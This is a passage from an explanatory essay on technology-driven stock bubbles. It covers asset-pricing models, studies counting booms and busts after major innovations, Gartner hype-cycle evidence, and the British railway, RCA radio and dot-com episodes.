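Pástor and Veronesi simulated 50,000 histories of this economy. It adopted the technology in only about 2% of them, and in those, the new firms' share prices typically soared and then slumped. Across all the histories, investors earned the return they expected. The pattern appears only when looking back at the technologies that succeeded, so nobody inside the model could have profited by predicting the fall. The boom and bust were larger when people were more uncertain about the technology and when the economy adopted it faster.

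Pástor and Veronesi tested their model on the internet and early American railways, using the beta of each technology's shares, which measures how strongly they move with the rest of the market. If a technology's risk is spreading to the whole economy, its shares' beta should rise. The beta of Nasdaq shares increased from 1.0 to 2.0 between 1997 and mid-2002, while the index rose fourfold and fell back. American productivity growth also rose, from about 1% a year in 2002 to 2.5% in 2004, which suggested that companies had by then put the internet to wide use.

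The beta of railway shares rose from about 0.2 in 1850 to 1.8 in 1856, the year a railway first crossed the Mississippi by bridge. Between June 1853 and October 1857, just as railways were becoming the main form of transport, railway shares fell by 58.3% and other shares by 33.9%.

The railway figures are noisy because each estimate of beta uses only 36 monthly returns. An embezzlement at a large trust company, the loss of a gold shipment at sea and a string of bank failures also contributed to the slump of 1857. For the internet, Pástor and Veronesi inferred the date of adoption partly from the peak in beta and the low point in share prices, so neither is independent evidence that adoption caused them. Another group's study of 252 traditional firms that launched commercial websites gives separate support. Firm-specific risk increased for those that launched before March 2000, while market-wide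 risk increased for those that launched later.

The model attracted new interest with the AI boom. Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) concluded from it that valuations of AI shares will fall as the economic importance of AI becomes clearer.

But Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, reran the model using the original code and found that the fall in prices depends on an artificial assumption. In the main version, the economy can adopt the technology only on one fixed date. Just before that date, a little good news can change the outlook from no adoption to immediate adoption, and the sudden jump in risk lowers the price. If the economy can adopt at any time, good news brings the expected date forward gradually, and the extra risk comes in small increases that never outweigh the better income. Prices then rise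 steadily until adoption.

Pástor and Veronesi also solved the flexible version and reported a similar boom and bust. But they plotted share prices relative to the book value of companies' assets. Gutierrez and Ready showed that this ratio can fall while prices rise, because book value grows faster. Gutierrez and Ready could produce a fall in prices themselves only with settings they considered implausible.

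They also tested the model's most distinctive prediction, that prices should fall while profits are still improving. In the internet crash, the profitability of highly priced Nasdaq firms fell along with their share prices. That fits the simpler story of uncertain growth, in which investors learn that growth will be low. For AI, Gutierrez and Ready found that prices and profitability rose together from October 2022 to December 2025, although about 70% of firms were already adopting AI. Their data end before AI shares fell in autumn 2026, and that fall would support the 2009 model only if the firms' profits kept improving during it.

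### Selling to someone more optimistic

All these models let investors start with the same beliefs. It is then hard to explain why they would speculate against each other, because a buyer could take an offer to sell as a hint that the seller knows something bad. Tirole (1982), in *On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations*, showed that speculation among rational traders requires inconsistent plans, unless the traders start with different beliefs or use the market as insurance.

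People can easily start with different beliefs about a new technology. Suppose a share will pay either $100 or nothing in two years, and ignore interest. Two groups of investors both put the chance of success at 50%, so each thinks the share is worth $50. In a year, a test result will come out, equally likely to be good or bad. The first group trusts the test and will raise its estimate to 80% after a good result or cut it to 20% after a bad one. The second group thinks the test is meaningless and will stay at 50%.

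If nobody can sell short, the most optimistic group sets the price. After a good result the first group will pay $80. After a bad result the second group will still pay $50. The average is $65, so today people in either group will pay $65 for a share they all believe is worth $50. The extra $15 is the value of the option to sell later to someone who the seller thinks has misread the evidence. If everyone then agreed about how to read the test, the price would lose that $15 without any news about the technology.

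Michael Harrison and David Kreps described this resale value in 1978, and José Scheinkman and Wei Xiong developed it in *Overconfidence and Speculative Bubbles* (2003). The economist Markus Brunnermeier, in his lecture slides, describes the option to resell as crucial to speculative bubbles. In Scheinkman and Xiong's model, the groups disagree because they are overconfident, with each overrating the reliability of the information it favours. This is a mistake, but a mild one, and nobody has to believe that prices will keep rising just because they have risen so far.

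The overpricing depends on the limit on short selling, because pessimists who could sell short freely would push the price back towards $50. Letting traders sell short did little to shrink bubbles in Porter and Smith's laboratory markets, but those traders knew the odds of every dividend, so they had much less to disagree about.

### Professionals who ride the bubble

*Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) explains why professional investors with plenty of money may prefer to join a bubble they have spotted rather than end it.

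"Bubbles and Crashes" (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) models a share whose price rises quickly, at first for good reasons. At some unknown date its value stops keeping up with the price, but enthusiastic amateurs who believe in a "new economy" go on buying. Professionals discover one after another that the share is overpriced, and none of them can tell whether they are among the first to know or the last. No single professional has enough money to bring the price down, so the bubble bursts only when enough of them have sold or when it reaches a maximum size.

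Each professional therefore weighs the gain from staying against the risk of a crash. Suppose the bubble makes up 30% of the price, and the share is beating a safe investment by 1.5% a month. Staying in pays as long as the chance of a crash in the coming month is below 5%, because a 5% chance of losing 30% is an expected loss of 1.5%. Someone who sells at the first sign of trouble misses most of the rise, so the professionals wait. If they learn of the bubble at times far enough apart, too few ever sell to burst it, and it grows to its maximum size even though they have all known about it for a long time.

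This also explains how minor news can cause a crash. An announcement that reveals little about the share's value still gives everyone a signal to sell at the same time. A modest price drop can do this too.

Abreu and Brunnermeier compare their model with the experience of hedge funds, lightly regulated investment funds for wealthy clients, during the internet boom. Managers who recognized that technology shares were overvalued could lose their jobs whether or not they held them. Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran the $8.2 billion Quantum Fund, knew the shares were overvalued and held them anyway. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," he said, and he resigned in April 2000 after heavy losses. The Tiger fund refused to buy technology shares and closed because its returns couldn't match those of funds that did.

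This bubble, unlike a rational one, needs some foolish people. The professionals profit by selling to amateurs who expect the growth to last forever, and nobody else would buy. In Barberis and colleagues' model, investors who know the asset's value sell early and wait, while in Abreu and Brunnermeier's they stay invested and help the bubble last.

### Fama's objection

Eugene Fama, a University of Chicago economist who shared the 2013 Nobel prize, doubts that anyone has shown bubbles to exist. His theory of efficient markets holds that prices reflect the available information. Testing it requires comparing prices with a model of fair value, and if the two differ, either the market or the model is wrong. Fama discusses this "joint hypothesis problem" in an interview with Walker, *Eugene Fama — For Whom is the Market Efficient?*.

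In the uncertain-growth example, an analyst who assumes 6% growth would calculate a fair multiple of 25, see the market paying 33, and report a bubble. The price would be right, and the analyst would be wrong to leave out the uncertainty. Wang and Chen accept that their measure of excess in AI shares has this weakness.

One reply, made in Institutional Investor's *The Great Divide over Market Efficiency*, is that only reasonable models of fair value should count. Otherwise a defender of the market could justify any price by inventing a model to fit it. This is sensible, but people disagree about which models are reasonable, especially for a technology with no track record.

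Another reply is to find mispricing that can be shown without a model, as in the laboratory markets. Real markets had such a case in March 2000, when the technology company 3Com sold a small part of its subsidiary Palm to the public and promised its own shareholders the rest, about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share. Palm ended its first day at about $95, so the promised shares were worth over $140, yet a 3Com share cost about $82. At least one of the two prices had to be wrong, whatever the right price for either company was. The economists Owen Lamont and Richard Thaler, who studied the case, found that investors had great difficulty borrowing Palm shares to sell short. Such cases are rare in real markets, though, and a mispriced pair of shares doesn't prove that a whole industry was overpriced.

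Surveys offer a third way around the problem, because they measure expectations without inferring them from prices. If prices are high because investors are willing to accept low returns, investors should expect low returns when prices are high. The investors in Greenwood and Shleifer's surveys expected high returns at those times. This is hard to reconcile with Pástor and Veronesi's account of the Nasdaq, which assumes that investors demanded little extra return for holding shares, but it doesn't undermine their basic point about uncertain growth.

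Fama's scepticism also depends on how he defines a bubble. In his Nobel lecture, *Two Pillars of Asset Pricing* (Fama, 2013), he defined it as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline", and said there was no reliable evidence that anyone could predict such declines. Greenwood et al. (2018) challenged him on those terms by testing whether sharp rises in an industry's shares make a crash more likely. But a rational bubble would not meet Fama's definition. In the example with the 16.7% growth rate, the share is overpriced from the first day and will almost certainly crash, yet its expected return is a normal 5% in every year until it does.

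## How often do new technologies go through an overshoot?

A theory of how a boom and crash might follow a new technology doesn't show that one usually does. Finding out how common they are also requires counting the technologies that never had one, which histories of famous bubbles leave out. Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch (2019), two business professors at the University of Maryland, set out to fill this gap in *Bubbles and Crashes*, a book unrelated to Abreu and Brunnermeier's paper of the same name. They compare the problem to breeding racehorses. A breeder might learn that most champions ate more oats than vegetables, but if the horses that finished last ate the same way, oats don't explain why the champions won.

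### Fifty-eight innovations

To avoid a list compiled with bubbles in mind, Goldfarb and Kirsch took 58 major innovations from research on long waves, the theory that economies speed up and slow down over several decades as important technologies arrive. The innovations appeared between 1850 and 1970 and include the telephone, antibiotics, nylon stockings, the jet engine and the transistor. For each one, they read histories and newspapers of the time to learn who expected to make money from it, and how. No database covered share prices for the whole period, so they rebuilt some price series from old newspapers.

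They then looked for booms and busts within a rolling seven-year window. Share prices vary more for untried ventures than for a well-understood utility, so a new venture's price had to swing further before they treated the movement as unusual.

Goldfarb and Kirsch called a boom and bust a bubble if many novice investors had entered the market and people were telling identifiable stories about how the technology would make them rich. They reasoned that novices lack the tools to judge whether a price makes sense. They treated an episode without these signs as a reasonable bet that turned out badly.

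They found that some major innovations set off bubbles and others did not. They say this holds even if a reader rejects their four-factor explanation.

One factor that makes an overshoot more likely is uncertainty, mainly about who will profit from a technology and how. Electric light amazed people around 1880, but nobody knew whether the money would come from selling bulbs or electricity, or whether to charge customers by the lamp, by usage or by subscription. Each possibility gives a different group of investors a reason to buy, and together they push up share prices across the sector. A strong patent makes this less likely because it concentrates investment in one company.

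There must also be publicly traded pure-play firms, meaning companies whose fortunes depend almost wholly on the technology. Someone excited by electric cars can buy Tesla shares, whereas General Motors shares are mostly a bet on other products. Many important technologies were developed inside private or diversified companies, so investors had no such shares to bid up.

Narratives, the third factor, lead many people to the same belief at once. Human flight makes a better story than Bakelite, the first synthetic plastic. After Charles Lindbergh flew across the Atlantic, 127 airline and aircraft companies went public.

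The last factor is novice investors, who tend to buy shares in things they have used themselves. To estimate when novices entered the market, Goldfarb and Kirsch tracked how many households owned shares and how many months an average worker had to work to buy an average share on the New York Stock Exchange. They present all four factors as raising the odds of a bubble, though one can form when few of the factors are present and may not form even when all four are.

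### Electric light in Cleveland and London

The best evidence for the role of access to shares comes from one lighting system that investors financed in two ways. On 29 April 1879, Charles Brush lit the main square of Cleveland, Ohio, with twelve arc lamps. People could see them from miles away, newspapers covered the event widely, and people came to see electric light as inevitable.

Brush's company, with a capital of $3 million, raised its money from Cleveland's business elite, who knew Brush or his backers personally. Later lighting and electrical ventures were financed in much the same way. Most of the investors seem to have wanted income from the shares rather than a quick profit from reselling them, which would have been hard because Cleveland had no stock exchange until 1900. Around forty dubious promoters also tried to raise money for lighting companies in the city, but there is little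 sign that they got much.

In London, the Anglo-American Brush company held the British rights to the same system. It set up local companies, known as "little Brushes", each with the exclusive right to build power stations and sell lighting in its own area. British electrical companies registered with £9 million of authorised capital in the first five months of 1882. In mid-May, Anglo-American Brush lost £600,000 in market value over three trading days, although its shares stayed above their face value.

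Goldfarb and Kirsch attribute the difference to the two share markets. The London Stock Exchange listed small companies and charged low commissions. Its traders settled their accounts once a fortnight, so they could buy shares they could not afford and sell them before payment was due. The New York exchange, where a Cleveland company might have listed, required settlement the next day and restricted its listings mostly to large companies. As late as 1914, the average company listed there was about five times the size of the average company listed in London. British journalists also wrote about electric light as an investment, rather than about its magic as American journalists did.

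London traders could also sell short, but short selling did not prevent the bubble, just as it did little to shrink bubbles in Porter and Smith's laboratory markets.

Goldfarb and Kirsch warn that one example should not convince anyone, and their comparison of Cleveland and London has a weakness they do not mention. They treat the investment as the same in both cities, but Clevelanders mostly bought into the inventor's own company and its offshoots, while Londoners bought into licence holders with untested local monopolies. The licence holders may have deserved more scepticism. And because shares in Cleveland seldom changed hands, nobody can tell whether investors there overpaid. People can put too much money into a technology even when thin trading prevents a visible boom in prices.

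The London crash did lasting harm. Parliament, encouraged by the gas companies, passed a law that slowed the spread of electric light, and London went without widespread electric street lighting well into the 1890s, after Paris and New York had installed it.

### The telephone

Even a well-documented case such as the telephone can be hard to classify. Alexander Graham Bell demonstrated it in 1876, but in mid-1879 investors would pay only $50 for National Bell shares with a face value of $100. Western Union, the leading telegraph company, was competing with Bell, and others were preparing to challenge his patents. Then National Bell and Western Union settled their legal disputes and agreed to stay out of each other's business. Within months, the last 500 shares of the issue sold for $600 each.

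Investors had a good reason to pay more for National Bell's shares, even though a twelvefold rise in under a year looks like mania. They had just learned that the company's most dangerous rival was leaving the market. Few of them were novices. National Bell had 338 shareholders, and twelve of them owned 56% of the shares. The others held more than eleven shares each on average, worth over $1,100 at face value, when the average American worker earned about $350 a year.

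The public could buy shares more easily after 1881, and Goldfarb and Kirsch reconstructed the later share price from Boston newspapers. Shares of American Bell, the successor company, stood at $145 in October 1881, reached $296 in March 1883 and fell to $150 by the summer of 1884, possibly because of the patent lawsuits. In 1887 the US Supreme Court granted Bell broad rights over the transmission of voice by wire, and the price hovered between $200 and $230 until late 1889.

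This closely resembles Gartner's curve, with a peak, a trough and a plateau below the peak. Someone who bought at the peak was still down 22% to 32% six years later, before dividends, while someone who bought in October 1881 was up 38% to 59%. But the turning points coincide with doubts about the patents at least as well as with any swing in enthusiasm. A buyer in 1883 could reasonably have believed that Bell would win in court, as it eventually did. Pástor and Veronesi's account of investors learning about an uncertain business fits the telephone better than extrapolation does.

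### Technologies that stayed quiet

Several of the most useful innovations had no boom, so a technology's importance is a poor guide to whether people will speculate on it. Goldfarb and Kirsch found no boom and bust for the laser or polyester. They also found no event that drew investors' attention to either one, and no plausible stories about how entrepreneurs would get rich from them. They found no speculation in insulin either, though it transformed the treatment of sick children.

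Television had many of the features that should lead to a bubble, and its shares rose sharply. Kirsch told Federal News Network that they then hardly fell, because television "kind of worked" as a business and "bailed out those early investors". He thinks investors had learned from radio, which was similar enough to make television's business model easier to understand. Kirsch and Goldfarb call an episode a bubble only if it pops, so television does not count as one.

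Looking for falling share prices is a sensible way to study crashes, but a poor way to measure how often expectations overshoot. Early buyers of television shares may have been as careless as buyers of radio shares, but luckier. Researchers who use this method will also miss any overshoot that ends without a crash.

### How well do the four factors predict?

Goldfarb and Kirsch scored each technology from 0 to 8 by how likely the factors made a bubble, then compared the scores with what had happened. Goldfarb has since given AI an 8. But some technologies that should have produced bubbles according to their scores did not, so a high score can be a false alarm, which is the error that matters most to someone worried about a current boom.

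They then applied the framework to 30 more recent technologies, including the internet, personal computers, liquid crystal displays and keyhole surgery of the abdomen. They had already fixed the framework and could not adjust it to suit the new cases, so the second set is a better test than the first. It is still not a forecast, because they knew what had happened to each technology when they scored it. Remembering the crash of 2000, for example, makes it hard to judge how persuasive the internet's story was in 1998.

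The definitions pose a more serious problem. Novices and narratives are two of the four factors that are supposed to predict bubbles, but Goldfarb and Kirsch also use them to decide whether a boom and bust was a bubble, so any episode they call a bubble must have both. The requirement for pure-play firms raises a similar problem, because without shares to trade there is no price to rise and fall. The factors can be tested fairly only on the narrower question of whether, among technologies with tradable shares, those with high scores have more booms and busts of any kind than those with low scores.

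Goldfarb has also judged bubbles in real time. In a 2019 Maryland Today interview, *Exploring Bubble Trouble*, he saw a bubble forming in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, and gave self-driving cars as the example. He thought Tesla was overvalued and called Bitcoin "another burst bubble". Tesla's shares rose more than tenfold over the next two years. Bitcoin had fallen a long way from its 2017 peak of nearly $20,000, but in 2021 it passed $60,000. Either price may have been too high, but a researcher would have classified Bitcoin's fall as a finished collapse in 2019 and as a dip in 2021.

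### A higher count

A second large study, *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Alina Sorescu, Sorin Sorescu and colleagues, 2018), used statistical tests to look for bubbles in the shares of companies that commercialised 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000. It found bubbles for 73% of the innovations, or about 37 of the 51. The study defines a bubble as a rapid rise in share prices followed by a decline, whatever the cause, so the 73% is a rate of booms and busts that includes reasonable bets that failed.

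The bubbles were larger for innovations that were more radical, more visible to the public, or more useful to other industries, as the smartphone was to app makers. The best-known examples give an exaggerated idea of the typical case, partly because people remember the visible technologies, which had the biggest swings.

Surprisingly, the companies' shares beat the market over the whole period from the start of the bubble to its end. Suppose a share goes from $100 to $300 and back to $140 while the market rises by 10%. That is a boom and bust, and anyone who bought at $300 has lost more than half, but a buyer at $100 is 40% up and the innovation evidently added value. The companies also raised more new capital when the bubble was larger. *A study of 175 years of stock market activity* (2018), the announcement from the study's publisher, INFORMS, presents this as a benefit for innovators,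 who can raise money on better terms. In British electric lighting, however, easy access to capital left the industry worse off.

The 73% applies only to companies with a share price, so it is probably higher than the rate for technologies in general. If 40 of 100 important innovations belonged to companies with traded shares, and 29 of those 40 had a boom and bust, the rate would be about 73% among the 40 and 29% among all 100. The first rate is relevant for a technology that already has many listed companies, and the second for a technology about which nothing is known yet.

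Major innovations also differ from major price rises. Most large national stock market booms do not end in a crash that wipes out the gains, according to economist William Goetzmann's count of 42 markets, reported by PBS.

### Checking Gartner's curve against its own charts

Gartner's curve describes expectations rather than share prices. Gartner publishes a new chart each year, so others can follow each technology across editions and check whether it moved as the curve implies.

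In 2016, Michael Mullany, an investor at the venture capital firm Icon Ventures, reviewed 20 years of Gartner's hype cycle charts in an article that Machine Learning Times reprinted as *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles*. Icon Ventures concluded that Gartner's predictions had held up "not that well." Mullany found that many technologies died, while others made progress when nobody was paying attention. Some important technologies drew no notice even as they became mainstream. *Worth Reading*, a 2020 summary of his lessons, adds that people sometimes had the right idea but built it badly, and that some problems took far longer to solve than expected.

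These results don't fit the hype cycle curve well. Some technologies died after a burst of attention and never climbed out of the trough, while others advanced unnoticed, without an initial peak.

The Economist's *Free exchange* column (2024) extended Mullany's work with more of Gartner's data and its own calculations, and concluded that the full cycle is rare. Perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies went from innovation to excitement, then to despondency, and finally to wide use. Many others became widely used without following that path. Of the technologies that fell into the trough, about six in ten did not rise again.

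These two figures together imply a third. If four in ten of the technologies in the trough recover, and those recoveries make up a fifth of all technologies, then about half of all technologies must have fallen into the trough:

share that fell = 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.50

Out of 100 technologies, roughly 20 would rise, fall and recover, 30 would rise, fall and stay down, and 50 would never go through the trough. This estimate is rough because it assumes that every technology that recovers ends up in wide use. If 15% of technologies complete the cycle instead of 20%, the share that falls drops to about 38%, and if 25% do, it rises to about 63%. On these numbers, disappointment is common but far from universal, and most technologies that fall do not recover.

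### Who puts the dots on the curve

All of these counts depend on where Gartner placed each technology. The company gauges confidence in an innovation from stock market activity, media mentions and client enquiries, according to The Irish Times' *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'*. Gartner has to decide how to weigh these measures and what to do when they conflict, so none of them determines a position by itself. The charts may also prompt client enquiries, since a company that sees a technology near the peak has a reason to ask about it. Gartner's guide *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (2003) has less than a page on how to position a technology.

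Gartner's analysts can also move a technology, rename it or drop it. In October 2026 the analyst Haritha Khandabattu described some entries on Gartner's latest AI chart as new to the cycle or "repositioned" on it. There are legitimate reasons for such changes, but each one interrupts the record that a reviewer needs. A technology may even disappear from the chart because it has matured so far that Gartner no longer considers it emerging.

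The length of the cycle is also flexible. Mark Raskino, a Gartner analyst, told The Irish Times that cycles can last 10 to 30 years, far longer than the firm's usual three to five. His example was customer relationship management (software and methods for tracking a company's dealings with its customers), which took about 20 years to become normal practice. If a cycle can last 30 years, almost none of the technologies on Gartner's charts have had enough time to be counted as failing to recover, and The Economist's six in ten would partly be a result of judging them too soon.

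Some technologies do reach the plateau at the end of the hype cycle. In Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle*, an analyst says this has happened with computer vision, which lets machines interpret images, and knowledge graphs, which store facts as a network of linked items.

Academic reviewers have raised similar doubts. Martin Steinert and Larry Leifer published an early critique in 2010, and in 2016 Ozgur Dedehayir and Steinert looked for hype cycles in Gartner's data and found inconsistencies in its reports. They suggested that researchers could study peaks and disappointments within existing models of how technologies mature, instead of relying on the hype cycle. Harro van Lente, Charlotte Spitters and Alexander Peine (2013) compared three cases in detail without using Gartner's placements: telephone calls over the internet, gene therapy, and superconductors that work at relatively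 high temperatures. The pattern of hype differed a good deal between them. How well a field coped with disappointment depended on how expectations of particular projects related to expectations of the field as a whole and of its place in society.

### Which technologies get counted

Each of these samples omits something, and the omissions bias the results in different directions. Goldfarb and Kirsch's list and Sorescu and colleagues' list include only innovations that turned out to be major. They leave out technologies that attracted heavy investment and then vanished, so they can't be used to estimate the chance that an exciting technology will prove worthless. Judging a whole group by the members that lasted, an error called survivorship bias, makes recovery look more likely than it is. It also explains why the shares in the 73% of cases could beat the market on average even after a bust.

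Gartner chooses its technologies before their outcomes are known, which avoids that error. But it chooses them because people are already talking about them, so its charts include too few of the technologies that spread without much attention. A sample of technologies chosen because people are excited about them will contain more peaks and more disappointments than a sample of everything engineers were working on at the time.

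## What happened in the railway, radio and internet booms?

Three of the largest technology booms, in British railways, American radio and the internet, left enough records to compare expectations with what companies built, how far prices fell, and how much use and income followed.

### Britain's railway mania

In the early 1840s Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway. Good harvests from 1842 to 1844 left people with money to invest, interest rates were low, and established lines were carrying more passengers and paying higher dividends. Promoters proposed hundreds of new lines. Each one needed Parliament's permission to force landowners to sell, so the mileage Parliament authorised each year is a fair measure of the excitement. Parliament authorised 805 miles in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846, but only 8 in 1850.

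Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota, has studied the episode at length. The figures in the table come from Odlyzko (2010), *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*.

| Year | Railway investment (£m) | Miles open | Revenue (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 4.8 | 2,044 | 4.5 |
| 1845 | 13.1 | 2,441 | 6.1 |
| 1847 | 43.9 | 3,945 | 8.4 |
| 1850 | 13.1 | 6,621 | 12.7 |
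| 1852 | 9.7 | 7,336 | 15.0 |
| 1860 | 10.9 | 10,433 | 26.4 |

In 1847, railway investment in Britain was 7.3% of gross domestic product and half of all investment in the country. Nearly all of it came from private individuals, including Charles Darwin, John Stuart Mill and the Brontë sisters.

Railway revenue more than tripled between 1843 and 1852, but it reached only a quarter of the £60 million a year that, by Odlyzko's estimate, investors implicitly expected by 1850 or 1852. Railway enthusiasts were thinking of a network of 20,000 to 30,000 miles by 1850 or 1851, and they hoped each mile would earn £2,000 to £3,000 a year. Either 30,000 miles at £2,000 or 20,000 miles at £3,000 gives £60 million, which would have been over 10% of gross domestic product and about as much as all national taxes.

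Odlyzko had to infer the £60 million because hardly anyone at the time added up the total. Investors usually judged a single line, and might have assumed that many of its rivals would never open. But the forecasts for single lines were also badly wrong. In *The Railway Mania* (2012), Odlyzko reports that promoters promised construction costs of about £20,000 a mile and yearly revenue of about £2,000 a mile. The new lines cost 50% to 100% more than that and mostly earned £1,000 to £1,500 a mile. Investors had counted on yearly revenue of 10% of construction costs and got between 2.5% and 5%, before the railway paid for staff and fuel.

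The East Anglian Railway did worse than most. Its promoters planned to build 87 miles of track for £764,400 and earn a yearly profit of £58,506, or 7.7% of the cost. By the end of 1848 they had spent £1,247,382 and built 68 miles. In 1855, after years of normal operation, the line's entire revenue was £46,694, or 3.7% of the amount spent.

Railway share prices fell slowly. Odlyzko cites an index that dropped 64%, from 167.9 in mid-1845 to 60.5 at the end of 1849. Charlotte Brontë wrote that her shares in one northern line, issued at £50, had once reached £120 and were now at £20. Because companies took years to build the lines Parliament had approved, spending peaked two years after share prices did. Even in 1850, shareholders were paying to finish lines they no longer believed in, because a finished line would at least earn a little.

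*Deriving the railway mania* (Campbell, 2013) argues that the way new railway companies sold their shares made both the rise and the fall in prices larger. An investor paid a small deposit and promised to pay the rest when the company asked for it. Suppose the deposit on a £50 share was £5. If other investors came to think the fully paid share would be worth £55, the £5 stake doubled in value. If they thought it would be worth £45, the stake was worthless, and the holder still owed £45. When construction began and companies called in the rest, the payments pushed prices down.

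### Were the railway investors deluded?

Odlyzko thinks investors in the railway boom of the 1840s had no excuse for expecting too much traffic. During the 1830s, specialists known as traffic takers forecast the revenue of proposed railways from the existing traffic on roads and canals, and their forecasts proved remarkably accurate. The method failed in the 1840s, partly because it ignored competition between railways. Odlyzko argues that anyone who looked carefully at the method and its record could have used ordinary arithmetic to see that there would not be enough traffic for all the railways.

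Gareth Campbell, an economist at Queen's University Belfast, argues in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (2012) that railway investors were short-sighted but rational. He compared the dividend yields of established railways (the dividend divided by the share price) with those of 22 large companies in other industries, for each of the 417 weeks from 1843 to 1850. A low yield means an expensive share. After he allowed for risk and size, the railways looked significantly overpriced in 80 of those weeks. The overpricing disappeared completely when he also accounted for each company's actual dividend growth over the next two years, but it reappeared in 41 weeks when he accounted for six years of growth. He concludes that investors forecast the next two years well and priced railways consistently with other shares on the basis of those forecasts.

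His evidence suggests that investors had no special mania for railways, but it doesn't show that they valued railways correctly, because most of a share's value comes from dividends paid more than two years ahead. If investors require a return of 4% and the dividend stays the same, the first two years account for only about 7.5% of the value.

Campbell quotes an 1845 investment pamphlet that valued railway shares as if the current dividend were permanent. By its rule, when money earned 4%, a £100 share paying 6% was worth £150 and one paying 10% was worth £250. Applied to the average dividends Campbell found for the established lines, the rule values a £100 share at £110 in early 1843, about £183 in July 1847 and about £73 at the end of 1850, a rise of 66% followed by a fall of 60%. Actual prices in his index rose 72% and then fell 57%. These changes are similar in size but differ in timing,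 because prices peaked in August 1845, almost two years before dividends did. Investors were looking ahead, but not far enough to anticipate the later fall in dividends.

Campbell argues that investors could hardly have looked further ahead. The first newspaper reports of the potato blight, which damaged the economy and helped cause the Irish famine, appeared only in September 1845, and the financial crisis of 1847 was even harder to foresee. This is a good defence of their failure to predict the recession, but a weaker one of their failure to predict the expansion of the network, which Parliament had approved in public, line by line. Campbell himself finds that railway dividends had also fallen after the smaller building boom of the 1830s.

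The railway boom of the 1830s probably misled people in the 1840s more than anything else. Share prices crashed in 1837, and sceptics said the railways were financial failures that paid dividends out of their shareholders' own capital. Then the lines opened and did well, and those who had sold in the panic looked foolish. In *This time is different* (2010), Odlyzko calls the boom a giant, wildly speculative mania that was profitable for investors. When the public heard the same warnings in the 1840s, they discounted them. Railway revenue had also grown about tenfold, which made another tenfold rise seem possible, but growth would now start from a much larger base of over 1% of gross domestic product.

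Researchers also disagree about who the investors were. Odlyzko describes most of them as new to share markets. In *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, Campbell and Turner examined extensive investor records and could class very few investors as naive. They also found that railway insiders invested a lot of their own money and did no better than other experienced investors, so the mania was not a scheme to cheat outsiders. Someone can be new to shares without being naive, but investor records are better evidence than anecdotes about investors such as the Brontës. If Campbell and Turner are right, the mania might not count as a bubble under Goldfarb and Kirsch's definition, which requires many novices.

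Another explanation, along the lines of Pástor and Veronesi's, is that prices fall because the whole economy comes to depend on a technology. Campbell and Turner (2010) tested this on daily railway share prices in *‘The Greatest Bubble in History’* and found little evidence for it.

Contemporaries blamed fraud, especially by George Hudson, the most powerful man in the industry, who had falsified accounts and stolen from his shareholders. Odlyzko thinks fraud hid the poor returns for a while and gave the public a scapegoat. Profits fell steeply at honest, well-run companies too, because they had all joined in the expansion.

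Railway revenue rose every year through the crash. By 1905 the railways of Britain and Ireland took in £109.4 million, far more than the £60 million investors had hoped for half a century earlier. The network reached about 24,000 miles in the early 1920s, within the range enthusiasts had predicted for 1850. In 1845 the humorist William Aytoun mocked the promoters with a story about an imaginary railway through an empty Highland valley. The Times later identified the valley as Strathfillan and reported that two railways ran through it by 1894.

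### Radio

The Radio Corporation of America (RCA) made radio sets, held the most important patents and ran broadcasting stations, so its shares were the obvious way to invest in radio. Goldfarb and Kirsch report that a share cost $43 in January 1926, $568 at the peak in September 1929 and $15 in 1932. RCA had not yet paid a dividend on its ordinary shares when the price peaked, so buyers were paying entirely for future income.

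Someone who bought RCA, investors' favourite radio share, at its 1929 peak had lost 97% by 1932. The Great Depression explains a large part of that, since the American stock market lost roughly 85% of its value over the same period. If RCA had fallen only as much as the market, a share would have been worth about $85 in 1932 instead of $15. Even with dividends included, RCA did not return to its 1929 price until the 1960s, by which time it made most of its money from television.

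Radio listening did not slump during the Great Depression, and Americans kept buying sets. About two in five American homes had a radio at the 1930 census, and more than four in five had one at the 1940 census.

In *Kindleberger Cycles & Economic Growth* (2021), the economist Randall Morck lists what the 1920s radio boom left behind: factories, radio stations, programme writers, advertising, police dispatch systems, ship-to-ship communication and radar. The list gives the boom's shareholders too much credit. Radar, for instance, came mainly from government and military research in the 1930s. But the factories and stations opened and stayed open, and RCA remained a leading company.

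RCA's shareholders backed a successful technology and the right company within it, but they paid too much. An investor who bought at $43 in 1926 lost about 65% by 1932, a smaller loss than on the average American share bought at the 1929 peak.

### The dot-coms

The internet boom gathered pace on 9 August 1995, when the browser company Netscape first sold shares to the public. Goldfarb and Kirsch give the Nasdaq's close that day as 1,005. The index peaked at 5,132 on 10 March 2000 and had fallen 78% to 1,114 by October 2002. Someone who bought the index on the day Netscape listed was still slightly ahead before inflation, but someone who bought at the peak did not recover the money in real terms until January 2018.

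A statistical test puts the start of the boom a little earlier. In *Is There an AI Bubble?*, Sarkar and Wells (2026) looked for the period when the index grew at an accelerating rate that ordinary random movements would not produce, and dated it from April 1995 to September 2000. This kind of test uses only prices, not the companies' income, so it can't settle whether the shares were worth the money.

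In February 2000, during the internet boom, shares in the online toy shop eToys traded at $86. This valued the company at $7.7 billion, 35% more than Toys "R" Us, which had made a profit of $376 million in 1999 and sold as much in a day as eToys sold all year, about $30 million. The chief executive of eToys, Toby Lenk, said the company was losing money fast "on purpose, to build our brand". It planned to win customers first and make profits later, expecting costs to fall as sales grew. Goldfarb and Kirsch say the whole sector shared this "get big fast" story. The strategy required investors to keep supplying cash until the profits arrived. By November 2000 the shares had fallen to $6.25, and eToys closed in March 2001.

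Novices were common at every level of the internet boom, unlike among the railway shareholders Campbell and Turner studied. Venture capitalists with less than five years' experience made 10% of all venture investments in the early 1990s and 40% by 2000. None of the founders had built an internet business before, because the industry was new.

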